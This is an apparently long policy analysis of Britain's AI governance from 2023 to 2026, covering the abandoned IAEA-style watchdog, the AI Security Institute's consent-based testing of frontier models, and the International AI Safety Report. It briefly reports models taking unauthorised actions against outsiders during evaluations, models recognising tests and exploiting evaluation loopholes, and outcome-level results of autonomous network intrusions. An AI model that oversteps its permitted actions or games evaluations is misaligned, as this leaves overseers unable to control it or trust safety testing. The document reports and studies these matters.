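António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed the IAEA comparison more clearly than Sunak did in public. On 12 June, the day Sunak told London Tech Week that Britain should be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, Guterres told reporters he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) reported that he found the model "very interesting" but noted that only member states could create such a body. He supported Sunak's summit but said "serious work" should come first, and he planned his own advisory body. The article also said Sunak had "also supported the idea", which went further than anything Sunak had said on the record.

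UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating an AI agency within the UN, but he did not offer to put it in London. He spoke on 18 July 2023 at the Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain had called and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired. Guterres welcomed calls from some countries for "a new United Nations entity" inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). It would gather expertise, help countries benefit from AI, and "establish and administer" agreed systems of monitoring and governance. He called the UN "the ideal place" for global standards.

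Guterres described three ways in which AI was harder to govern than the dangers the UN was used to. Powerful models were already available to the public. Unlike nuclear material, AI tools could cross borders and leave very little trace. Private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. The first two are arguments against copying the IAEA too closely, although he presented them as reasons for a universal approach.

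Cleverly had a good opportunity to propose the agency, if Britain still wanted it, because the secretary-general had just praised the IAEA as a model in a debate that Britain had arranged. Instead, he set out four principles, that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He named eight existing forums and organisations that Britain regarded as partners or whose work it wanted to build on, and he mentioned the autumn summit. The closest he came to proposing an institution was to say that there was an urgent need to shape "the global governance of transformative technologies".

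The other members had very different views. China supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN but insisted that each country should be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and thought that even a proper discussion of the risks would probably take years. The American representative described what his government was doing at home and proposed no agency. France called the UN "an irreplaceable framework". Brazil and Ghana did not want the Security Council to dominate the subject, and Brazil preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Mozambique came closest to OpenAI's position, saying that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments should negotiate a treaty to "govern and monitor its use".

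Several members said at the meeting that they wanted AI governance to happen at the UN. Nobody proposed London as the seat of an agency, but little can be read into that because the meeting was about peace and security. Developing countries had a further reason to prefer the UN, because they had a vote there, while most of them had no place at the G7 and could not expect one among Britain's "like-minded countries".

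The allied countries also had a forum already. Britain belonged to the G7, but Japan chaired it in 2023 and had launched the Hiroshima AI process, in which the seven governments and the EU worked on common principles for advanced AI. At Luleå the Americans and Europeans had said their own work would complement it. Days before the Bletchley summit in November, the G7 released a code of conduct for companies developing advanced systems, an equivalent of the voluntary code that Blinken and Vestager had talked about in May.

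The Hiroshima process gave Britain's closest partners a way to coordinate their policies without a treaty or a new headquarters, and Cleverly called it an important partner. It did not replace a regulator, since it had no inspectors and companies could ignore its code without penalty.

### How much weight Britain had

British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, according to Stanford University figures quoted by Bloomberg. This was less than a third of the Chinese total and less than a tenth of the American one. Sunak often described Britain as the third AI power. It may have been on these figures, but it was far behind the other two.

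Sunak's case rested on Britain's AI expertise as well as money. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and OpenAI had chosen the city for its first office abroad. Sunak said it would be hard to find a Western country other than the United States with more expertise in AI. Dowden told the UN General Assembly that Britain's technology companies and universities gave it "the grounding to make AI a success and make it safe" (Peltz, 2023, *Britain uses UN speech*). Independent witnesses agreed with some of this. Birtwistle thought Britain was ahead in developing AI testing and auditing, and Triolo thought being outside the EU gave it a small advantage as a convener, particularly with China.

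Some of these strengths depended on the United States. DeepMind belonged to Google, which the American government could regulate more easily than Britain could. Bloomberg noted that Sunak had sought Biden's backing in June before going ahead with the summit, and took this as a sign that Britain was the junior partner.

Yet a host country does not need to be powerful. Austria had no nuclear weapons when it became the home of the IAEA, and it was neutral in the Cold War, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to worry that the other would control the agency's host. On this view, Britain's position was a bigger obstacle than its size. It was a close American ally with its own companies competing in AI, and it wanted to lead the new system as well as host it. Sanchez-Graells noted that the government's £100 million taskforce was also meant to build up British AI. He argued that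 a country trying to catch up with the United States and China might want to shape global standards to suit its own digital strategy.

### Which of these obstacles Britain admitted to

British officials acknowledged only a few of these problems as reasons for not creating an agency. Clifford cited one directly when he said that most countries would want their own capabilities. He made his remarks to MPs about slow UN bodies and separate Chinese and Western markets after the summit, in answer to questions on other subjects. No British minister said in public that the Americans had refused, that the EU's law left no room for a London regulator, or that Britain lacked the influence to host one.

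The EU had been working on its AI law since 2021 and Britain's relatively small size was not new, so neither fact explains why the government's tone changed between June and July 2023, unless Downing Street had only just considered them. The Conservative backlash over China came in September, two months after Sunak had told MPs that an IAEA for AI was a long way off. It may have made a return to the idea less likely, but it cannot have caused the first retreat.

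Sunak's visit to Washington on 7 and 8 June probably best explains his retreat from the watchdog idea. He came back with public American support for a summit but not for a watchdog, and within a month he was playing the watchdog down. Biden's officials may have told him privately that they would not support one, or his own advisers may have decided that only the summit was achievable. Either would explain the sequence, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

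### The case for convening

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, called Britain's AI Safety Summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). Britain had brought together the United States, the EU, China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, along with the heads of the leading companies, and had won support for a scientific report and a testing institute. Cuéllar thought the relationships formed there were arguably just as important as the commitments.

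Cuéllar was not a neutral judge. His staff had worked with the British government on the summit and, by his account, had argued for an expert panel, helped sketch out the idea of an institute, and pressed for testing before release. He also gave the summit too much credit by writing that China had signed the testing commitment, though China was not in that session.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged the summit a success within narrow aims. He thought that two weeks earlier its results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". But he wrote that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to global leadership, and might not do so again. He thought Britain had little chance of leading the development of a regime that included both the United States and China.

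Gill's judgement supports the case for convening, because a summit required little of the governments involved. The United States could attend and open its own institute the same week, the EU could attend and finish its law, and China could sign a declaration on the first day and miss the second. A regulator would have required all of them to give something up. Bradford made a similar point before the summit, telling the Lords committee that it would be "naive" to expect the beginning of a treaty and that doing so would set Britain up for failure. She recommended a shared scientific assessment instead, as something governments could agree on despite their political differences.

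The weakness of convening summits is that the host soon changes. South Korea was to hold the next one within six months and France the one after, and Gill suspected that British influence might already have peaked. A permanent organisation would have kept staff and meetings in London for decades, whoever was prime minister, as the IAEA has in Vienna. There was also some interest in a less ambitious shared body than a regulator. MacCarthy told the peers that one of the best possible results of the British summit would be some understanding on an international AI safety institute to evaluate risks and capabilities.

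Britain probably gained more from the summit than it would have from campaigning for a regulator, since such a campaign would very likely have failed publicly. It is much less certain whether Britain could have won agreement to a small international testing body. The American institute made agreement less likely, but MacCarthy's suggestion would have required far less of other governments than an inspectorate, and there is no published evidence that Britain tried.

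### American, Chinese and UN positions since 2025

The United States has moved from preferring national institutions to openly opposing international ones. In September 2025 the UN Security Council held another high-level debate on AI, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported. The United States argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Kratsios repeated the position at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February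 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to the Daily Tribune (2026).

Biden's officials never offered to join an AI agency either, but Raimondo had at least talked about global coordination and cited the nuclear age as a precedent. A British prime minister who revived the London plan now would be asking the US government to accept something it has ruled out in principle.

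China's stated position has changed much less. In September 2025 it backed a central role for the UN, according to MEXC's *The US rejects the UN's centralized AI governance* (2025), a brief news summary on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. This is close to what its ambassador said in 2023. Supporting the UN as a coordinator does not commit China to admitting inspectors, and China's insistence in 2023 that each country should govern AI in its own way suggests it would resist them.

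In 2023 Guterres wanted an entity that could administer a monitoring system, but the UN has since set up weaker institutions. On 25 September 2025, the day after the Security Council debate, it launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with annual meetings to begin in Geneva in 2026, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The dialogue is only a forum for governments and others to discuss safety, the lack of AI capacity in developing countries, and how to make national rules compatible. The UN has also convened a scientific panel.

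## The national testing institute that took the regulator's place

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the plans to Parliament in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Press reports in June had described a regulator, but the document says that "the Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation."

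### What the founding paper set up

The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to test advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The tests would examine whether models could help criminals and weapon-makers, whether they could harm society, for example through bias or manipulation, how strong their safeguards were, and whether they could escape human control.

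The taskforce had started with £100 million. The institute would get the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. It also got priority on the government's new research supercomputers. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as the institute's unpaid chair. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI, stayed with Donelan's department. This separated the safety work from the industrial policy that had dominated the taskforce's launch in April.

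The paper repeated Sunak's argument against leaving the tests to the companies, and added that only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

According to the paper, the institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. An evaluation would not be a "pass/fail test" or set conditions for deployment. There was a good scientific reason for this, because testers who find no dangerous ability may have missed it, and a government certificate could have given false comfort. But it also meant that the institute could not stop a release.

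Sam Altman had told the US Senate in May that the IAEA offered a precedent. In the UK Government's press release for the launch, he said the institute could advance "the science of the measurement and evaluation" of risks. The American and Singaporean governments agreed to work with it. Germany was more reserved, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute and looked forward to exploring ways to cooperate.

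### The testing agreement at Bletchley Park

On the day of the launch, the UK government also announced a "ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing", which governments and companies had agreed that afternoon. *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the plan. It is a chair's statement, in which the UK government summarised the session as host.

Eleven governments took part: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. The statement names ten companies, counting Google and its subsidiary separately: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

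They "recognised the importance" of working together on testing the next generation of models. Tests for the most harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after" release. Governments planned to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with countries where a model would be in use, when it was safe to do so. No company promised to give a specific model to a specific government by a set date, and the statement sets no penalty for refusing.

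Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow testing before deployment. Matt Clifford had already told the same MPs that the companies could walk away, so "voluntarily" was accurate. But her description went further than the published text, which describes what ought to happen and does not give the institute permission to do anything.

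The statement divided testing along national lines, which suited Britain badly because it left OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the American government. It also preserved the right of countries where a model is in use to protect their own citizens, so Britain could still argue for access. Britain could also cite the promise of "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced in June. But the companies had made that promise to the taskforce, and the founding paper says only that the government "will seek" the same access for the institute.

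### One test, from access to result

On 1 December 2026 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, published a report on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The test is a good one to trace from start to finish because the models did about as badly on safety as a model can.

The institute needs a company's agreement before it can test a model. The government said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release around the start of September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. For the AI Security Institute's December report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers worked with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, according to its abstract. Ordinary customers cannot switch them off, so OpenAI presumably arranged it. Clifford had told MPs in 2023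 that the same form of access as the public would have was enough, so in this respect the institute now gets more than Britain first asked for.

In an account of its first year, the AI Security Institute described three testing methods. In automated tests, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. Experts in a particular threat also work through detailed scenarios with the model. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials, volunteers such as novices or computer science students attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers measure how much better they do. The institute combines these methods because it considers no single test sufficient.

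The institute tested the Astra models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the last, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model used as a control, failed every time.

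No security team was defending the network in the test, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The public version also has safeguards that the tested one lacked. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the setup mistake cannot explain the difference between the models. The cost would deter few attackers, since the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

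The institute published its findings in this case, but it does not always do so and has said that it cannot release everything. The government will not say which models the institute has access to. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer that the government gave no "running commentary" on access, for commercial and security reasons.

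The institute could not order OpenAI to change, restrict or withdraw GPT-6.2 Astra. The official response was instead useful advice for the possible victims. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience at once, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. A developer that respects the institute may well act on its findings, but it does not have to.

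A regulator with legal powers could have acted differently at almost every stage.

| Stage | The institute | A regulator or inspectorate with legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The company agrees to provide it | A right to demand it |
| Models the company has not mentioned | No right to look for them | Could inspect premises and records |
| Findings | Goes to the company and government; some published | Formal ruling that the company has or has not complied |
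| A dangerous result | Advice and warnings | Could order changes, delay release or revoke a licence |
| Refusal to cooperate | No penalty | Fines, or referral to a higher authority |

The powers in the right-hand column exist elsewhere. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a provider that refuses. The institute's testers probably learn more about a model's abilities than an inspector counting chips would, but they see only what a company shows them.

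### Which companies shared their models in 2024

The institute's lack of legal force became an issue within three months. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute to work faster. Sources close to the companies pointed out, in remarks relayed by China Daily, that the law did not require companies to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests. Hogarth replied on LinkedIn that companies had agreed "governments should test their models before they are released", and that the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said testing was under way, but neither the spokesperson nor Hogarth said what would happen if a test went badly.

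In April, Politico reported that the institute had not received most of the access it expected. Four people close to the matter said OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving them to the institute first. In March, Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without allowing time for British testing. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was the only leading developer that had given access before release.

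Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though he said the company was working with the institute. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His reply was awkward for the British government, which had called its own institute a global hub, but it was consistent with the Bletchley statement, which made each government responsible for the models developed in its own country.

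Politico's report may have been too bleak. One commentator on AI policy wrote that people at the institute and at a leading company had privately said the report was badly wrong and that DeepMind was not alone in sharing unreleased models. Nobody published evidence for this. In May, Hogarth confirmed in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release. He wrote of "real engagement" from leading companies and promised more details later. His statement is compatible with Politico's account, but he might have written the same thing if several companies had insisted on secrecy.

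In a report that year, the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, "in contravention of the agreement" at the summit. This overstated the agreement, whose text contained no promise that a developer could break. Naming companies would still have been a kind of penalty, and it would not have needed a new law. Narayan's answer of January 2026 shows that the government preferred to be discreet.

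Access to models improved in 2024. In April the British and American institutes promised to work together on testing, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute see major new models before release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. By November the British institute had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI, according to Hersey (2024) in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That total is weak evidence of how well the Bletchley agreement was working, because it does not separate unreleased models from those already on sale, and the institute's April 2024 tests used only public models.

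### The law that did not come

Donelan gave her fullest defence of having no AI law in evidence to MPs on 13 December 2023. Greg Clark, the chair, pointed out that the government's white paper in March had expected to give existing regulators a legal duty to have regard to its five AI principles. He asked why the government did not pass a single-clause Bill to do that.

Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone. She said a proper law would have to cover more, and the government did not yet understand the risks well enough to write one. She feared that legislating too early would stifle innovation, as she thought the EU might be doing. She repeated that there was no time to pass a law before the next models arrived. When Clark asked how one clause telling regulators to follow the government's own principles could stifle anyone, she did not really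 answer.

Her case against a single AI regulator was better. She said that AI was in every sector, so a separate regulator would duplicate the work of existing regulators of medicine, broadcasting or competition, and that it would take a long time to set up. This is convincing for AI in hospitals or banks, but less so for frontier models, which a few companies develop before any hospital or bank uses them, and which no existing British regulator was responsible for examining. The institute existed to fill that gap, but it didn't have a regulator's powers.

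Donelan told the committee that "every Government will have to legislate eventually" and presented the institute's research as preparation for legislation. The Labour Party, which won the election of July 2024, had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 officials still expected legislation to underpin the institute's powers. Hersey reported that this would make it easier to work with more companies.

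By December 2026 Britain still had no law specific to frontier AI, and the institute still relied on companies' consent. Narayan, by then the minister for AI with a seat at the cabinet table, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In November rights groups were still asking the prime minister for an AI Bill with an independent oversight body. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under its rules and make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it does not deal with the developers of models that attackers might use.

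Narayan's speech unintentionally supports the case for a law. He compared the present with the 1830s, when Parliament had passed acts to protect children in the mills but nobody could enforce them until the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The institute has far more experts than the factory inspectorate began with, but no comparable legal power. An act of Parliament allowed the inspectors of 1833 to enter a mill without its owner's consent.

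### A larger institute with less certain access

The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper had included bias among its subjects, so the change narrowed the institute's work as well as its name.

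The institute also moved closer to the prime minister. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, broke up the technology department and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). He set up a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to handle overall strategy, separate from the 2023 taskforce. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer since 2024, became its vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

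When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and in October 2026 Narayan said it had over a hundred technical experts. Bloomberg has described the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The latest Budget provided another £500 million, but the government is dividing that between testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's share is not clear from the announcement.

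The AI Security Institute's tests in 2026 showed how quickly models were improving. In April it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Less than eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy, a harder network. The institute's reputation for safe testing suffered in July, when models under evaluation took unauthorised actions against people outside the test. The actions caused no real-world harm, but the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls the episode "a serious incident".

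The institute's access to American models became less certain just as it was getting better at testing them. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without giving it to the institute first, although comparable American organisations had access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit it. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That seems inconsistent with the reports of 2024, unless the newspaper was counting only from when companies began to share models regularly. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic, and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra as evidence that cooperation continued.

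Three weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported the request, citing Politico, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

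By December the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the White House had not cut it off from OpenAI altogether. The request was for the United States to go first. But companies release new models every month or two, so a delay of a few weeks matters a great deal to a body meant to warn people before a model's release.

Before the White House's request became public, observers had drawn different lessons from Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1. The Next Web collected several of them. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, saw a "worrying precedent", partly because he thought the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it "unserious"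 for a British AI strategy to rely on the institute for more than another two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

Newton-Rex's remedy would help against a company that was reluctant to have its models tested. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, and few companies would want to give up that market. The remedy would help much less if the White House told a company not to hand over a model, because a British law could keep the model out of Britain but could not get it tested. A regulator in London would have faced the same difficulty unless the United States had joined the treaty establishing it and complied with its terms.

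The AI Security Institute has gained influence over its own government. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI's capabilities could, on the present course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day, announced that he would chair a cabinet committee on AI, and asked for international guardrails. No company had to change anything as a result.

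### How much of the "international offer" came true

The permanent institution that Oliver Dowden had wanted in September 2023 was set up within six weeks of his UN speech. The "international offer" meant to accompany it developed more slowly, mostly through agreements between national institutes. The British institute first formed partnerships with the United States and Singapore, then reached an agreement with Canada in May 2024 that allowed staff exchanges. It also announced an office in San Francisco, closer to the AI companies.

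In May 2024 the institute also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. A government without a large technical team could now run its own tests, at least on public models. Free software probably does more than another declaration would to give countries the capabilities Clifford expected them to want.

More broadly, Hogarth hoped for a network of institutes that would share the work and make it "simpler for frontier AI companies to engage with countries", which directly answered Clegg's complaint about hoops. At the Seoul summit that month, the eleven governments that had joined the Bletchley testing session agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November. Its members compare methods and have run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network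 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes.

The network is the closest thing to an international version of the institute, but it has no authority over companies or its own members, so it cannot require the United States to share a model or a result with the others. China was not a founding member. Such a network works best when the country with the most advanced models wants to share them, and the White House's request of September 2026 suggests that this willingness can change quickly.

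Victoria Collins called in June 2025 for a British-based AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but none has been created. Burnham has instead returned to Dowden's approach. In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he offers other countries the institute's "capabilities and expertise" and offers companies independent evaluations. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

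One of Burnham's four guardrails is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". This is closer to inspection than anything Sunak put in the Bletchley texts. The announcement does not say who would appoint the experts, whether a company could refuse them, or what would happen after a bad report. For now, Burnham is asking the companies to cooperate, as Sunak did.

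## The international scientific report

The AI Safety Institute took over the testing that a London watchdog might have done. Britain planned to have the evidence assessed in an international report, which was no longer modelled on the IAEA. On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak proposed a "truly global expert panel" inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose purpose, he said, was "to reach an international scientific consensus".

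### Assessing evidence instead of checking compliance

IAEA inspectors check whether a country is doing what it promised. The IPCC, which has no inspectors, reviews the published research on climate change and sets out what scientists know, how sure they are and where they disagree. Its procedures (IPCC, 2013) describe its summaries for governments as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". A report can estimate the effect of a carbon tax, for example, but it should not recommend one.

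Governments give up very little to take part in a scientific report of this kind. They nominate experts, comment on drafts, and remain free to ignore the conclusions, whereas a government that joins an inspectorate has to admit foreign staff and risk a public finding against it. Companies also have less to fear, because summarising the research on a model doesn't require access to it. China did not take part in the Bletchley session on testing, but it did nominate an expert to the report's panel, which didn't require letting anyone into a Chinese laboratory. But a review of published research will not reveal a model that a company has kept secret.

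### From Sunak's panel to Bengio's report

In his October speech, Sunak said the panel itself would publish a "State of AI Science report". A week later, at the end of the summit, he announced that "the whole international community has agreed" and that every country had committed to nominate experts (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

This was an exaggeration. The chair's statement of the same day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), lists 29 countries and the European Union, and describes a smaller project than Sunak had proposed. The panel would now only advise. Yoshua Bengio would chair the report, supported by a group of academics. The report would cover only the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, summarise existing research without adding new research, and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. Britain wanted it ready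 before the next summit, six months away.

No official explained why the panel had become an advisory body. The deadline is a likely reason. One government could commission a professor quickly, but a panel with its own authority would have needed rules and elections that the countries had not begun to discuss.

In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* set out the details. Bengio would have the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The United Nations and each nation at Bletchley Park could nominate a member of the advisory panel, which would meet at least twice for each report. Members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix, but could not block the text.

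Britain kept a large role in the project. Its science department had commissioned Bengio, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and the new AI Safety Institute supplied the secretariat. The secretariat was to form the panel, advise Bengio on choosing writers, and collect the panel's comments. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) said it would keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". A year later the secretariat was still at the institute, though it now shared the work with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The 2026 edition of the report is also under Crown copyright.

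The arrangement gave Britain a small, lasting version of what Sunak had wanted in June 2023, an international AI project with its office in London. This does not show that Britain influenced the findings, over which the writers had full discretion.

### How closely the report follows the IPCC

The UK government said that "best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC" had inspired the report's principles. Both the report and the IPCC review existing research and stay neutral on policy, but their procedures are quite different.

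| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two UN bodies founded it in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it | A statement by Britain as chair of the summit, then terms that Britain published |
| Selection of authors | Governments and observer organisations suggest names, and the IPCC's elected bureaux choose | The chair chooses |
| Government approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | None; governments' nominees comment and the chair decides |
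| Frequency | A full assessment every five to seven years | About once a year, with shorter updates |

The line-by-line approval applies only to the IPCC's summary for policymakers. Governments "accept" the much longer underlying report without going through its wording (IPCC, 2024). The scientists attend the approval session to make sure any changes to the summary are consistent with the full report. The summaries of recent assessments grew by 17–53% during government review and approval.

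The process is laborious, but it makes the summary harder for governments to disown. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, quotes the former IPCC chairman Rajendra Pachauri telling an audience that their own governments had approved the report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". Governments have not approved the AI report in this way. China nominated a panel member, but its government has not agreed to any of the text. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

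In return, the AI report comes out much faster than the IPCC's. The IPCC normally gives experts eight weeks to review a first draft, and governments and experts at least eight more to review the second. Several frontier models could come out in those sixteen weeks. The panel's full assessments appear every five to seven years, according to *The IPCC* (2008, updated 2018), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American non-profit. At that rate, a first assessment of AI commissioned at Bletchley Park would be due between late 2028 and late 2030.

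### The editions of 2024 and 2025

The interim report came out in May 2024, just before the summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, thirty countries, the EU and the UN had nominated its advisory panel. The AI Security Institute described the report at the time as identifying the risks of general-purpose AI, evaluating technical methods for assessing and reducing them, and pointing out where scientists disagreed. "General-purpose AI" had replaced the British term "frontier AI".

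The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, a month later than planned. It was written by 100 experts, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Lewis Silkin's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a short notice from a law firm. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a page it later updated, lists the panel as 30 countries plus the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States was among the supporters, and the edition named the US Commerce Department. The report grouped the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Lewis Silkin's notice also says the report called for "urgent and adaptable action by policymakers", which is surprising because its terms ruled out policy recommendations.

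The technology had changed so much that a year was too long to wait for the next report, so Bengio's team published two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025. The November update covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

### The 2026 edition

The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed, though the writing team had just over 30 members. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated the panel.

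The main finding on testing in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", which is discouraging for the institute that hosts the secretariat. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. If the report is right, even an inspectorate with full access to every model could have reached the wrong conclusion about some of them.

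The findings on risk are more mixed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in cyber operations, but it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Current systems could not yet escape human control, though they were improving at some of the relevant skills. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more powerful models, but most risk-management efforts were still voluntary.

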